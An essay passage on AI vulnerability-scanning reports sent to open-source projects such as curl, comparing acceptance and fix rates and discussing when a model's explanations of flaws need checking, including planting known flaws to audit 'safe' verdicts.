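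That is only partly true of curl. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the project had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and left nine undecided. It had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports it had decided on, far below 94.2%. These reports came through a service that, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends findings without human review to projects that ask for them. One project can't represent the rest, and a maintainer may reject a real bug because it poses no security risk, while the outside firms would still have counted it as valid.

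VulnCheck, a security company, also counted the outcomes for flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Of 7,349 entries, 217 were marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. According to Poireault, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard lists more fixes, 629 out of 5,087 reported flaws, so the ledger is probably out of date. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and found only part of it justified. He adds that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with the same model and fix in their own products.

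Even 629 is only 12% of the reported flaws. The other reports weren't necessarily wrong, because repairs take time and many maintainers are volunteers. A duplicate may well describe a real flaw that somebody else reported first, but a maintainer still has to read it.

### When the reasons are worth checking

Checking reports now takes most of the work. If a maintainer spends an hour on each report, finding a real flaw takes an average of just over an hour when 94% of reports are real, and more than four hours when 24% are, as at curl. A working test that takes five minutes to run saves most of that time, regardless of how good the explanation is.

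A maintainer has good reason to accept any report of a flaw that a test confirms, even if the model explains the flaw wrongly, because a programmer can start from the crash and find the cause without the model's help. Lu and colleagues use strict scoring and count such a report as a miss. That makes sense for measuring how well a model reasons, but a maintainer who threw the report away would leave a real flaw in the software.

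The argument is weaker when somebody acts on the explanation. A model that blames the wrong line may also write the repair, and a bad repair can pass if it is tested only on the original packet. People also rely on the stated cause to decide how urgent the flaw is or to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the project. For these purposes, the repair test with values on both sides of the limit takes little work compared with having an expert read the whole trace.

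A model's reasons matter most when its verdict is "safe", because there is no crash to confirm it. In a scan of 10,000 functions, nearly all the verdicts will be "safe", and nobody can read that many explanations. A company can instead plant known flaws among the functions, count how many the model calls safe, and have experts read a sample of explanations for the code where a missed flaw would do the most harm.
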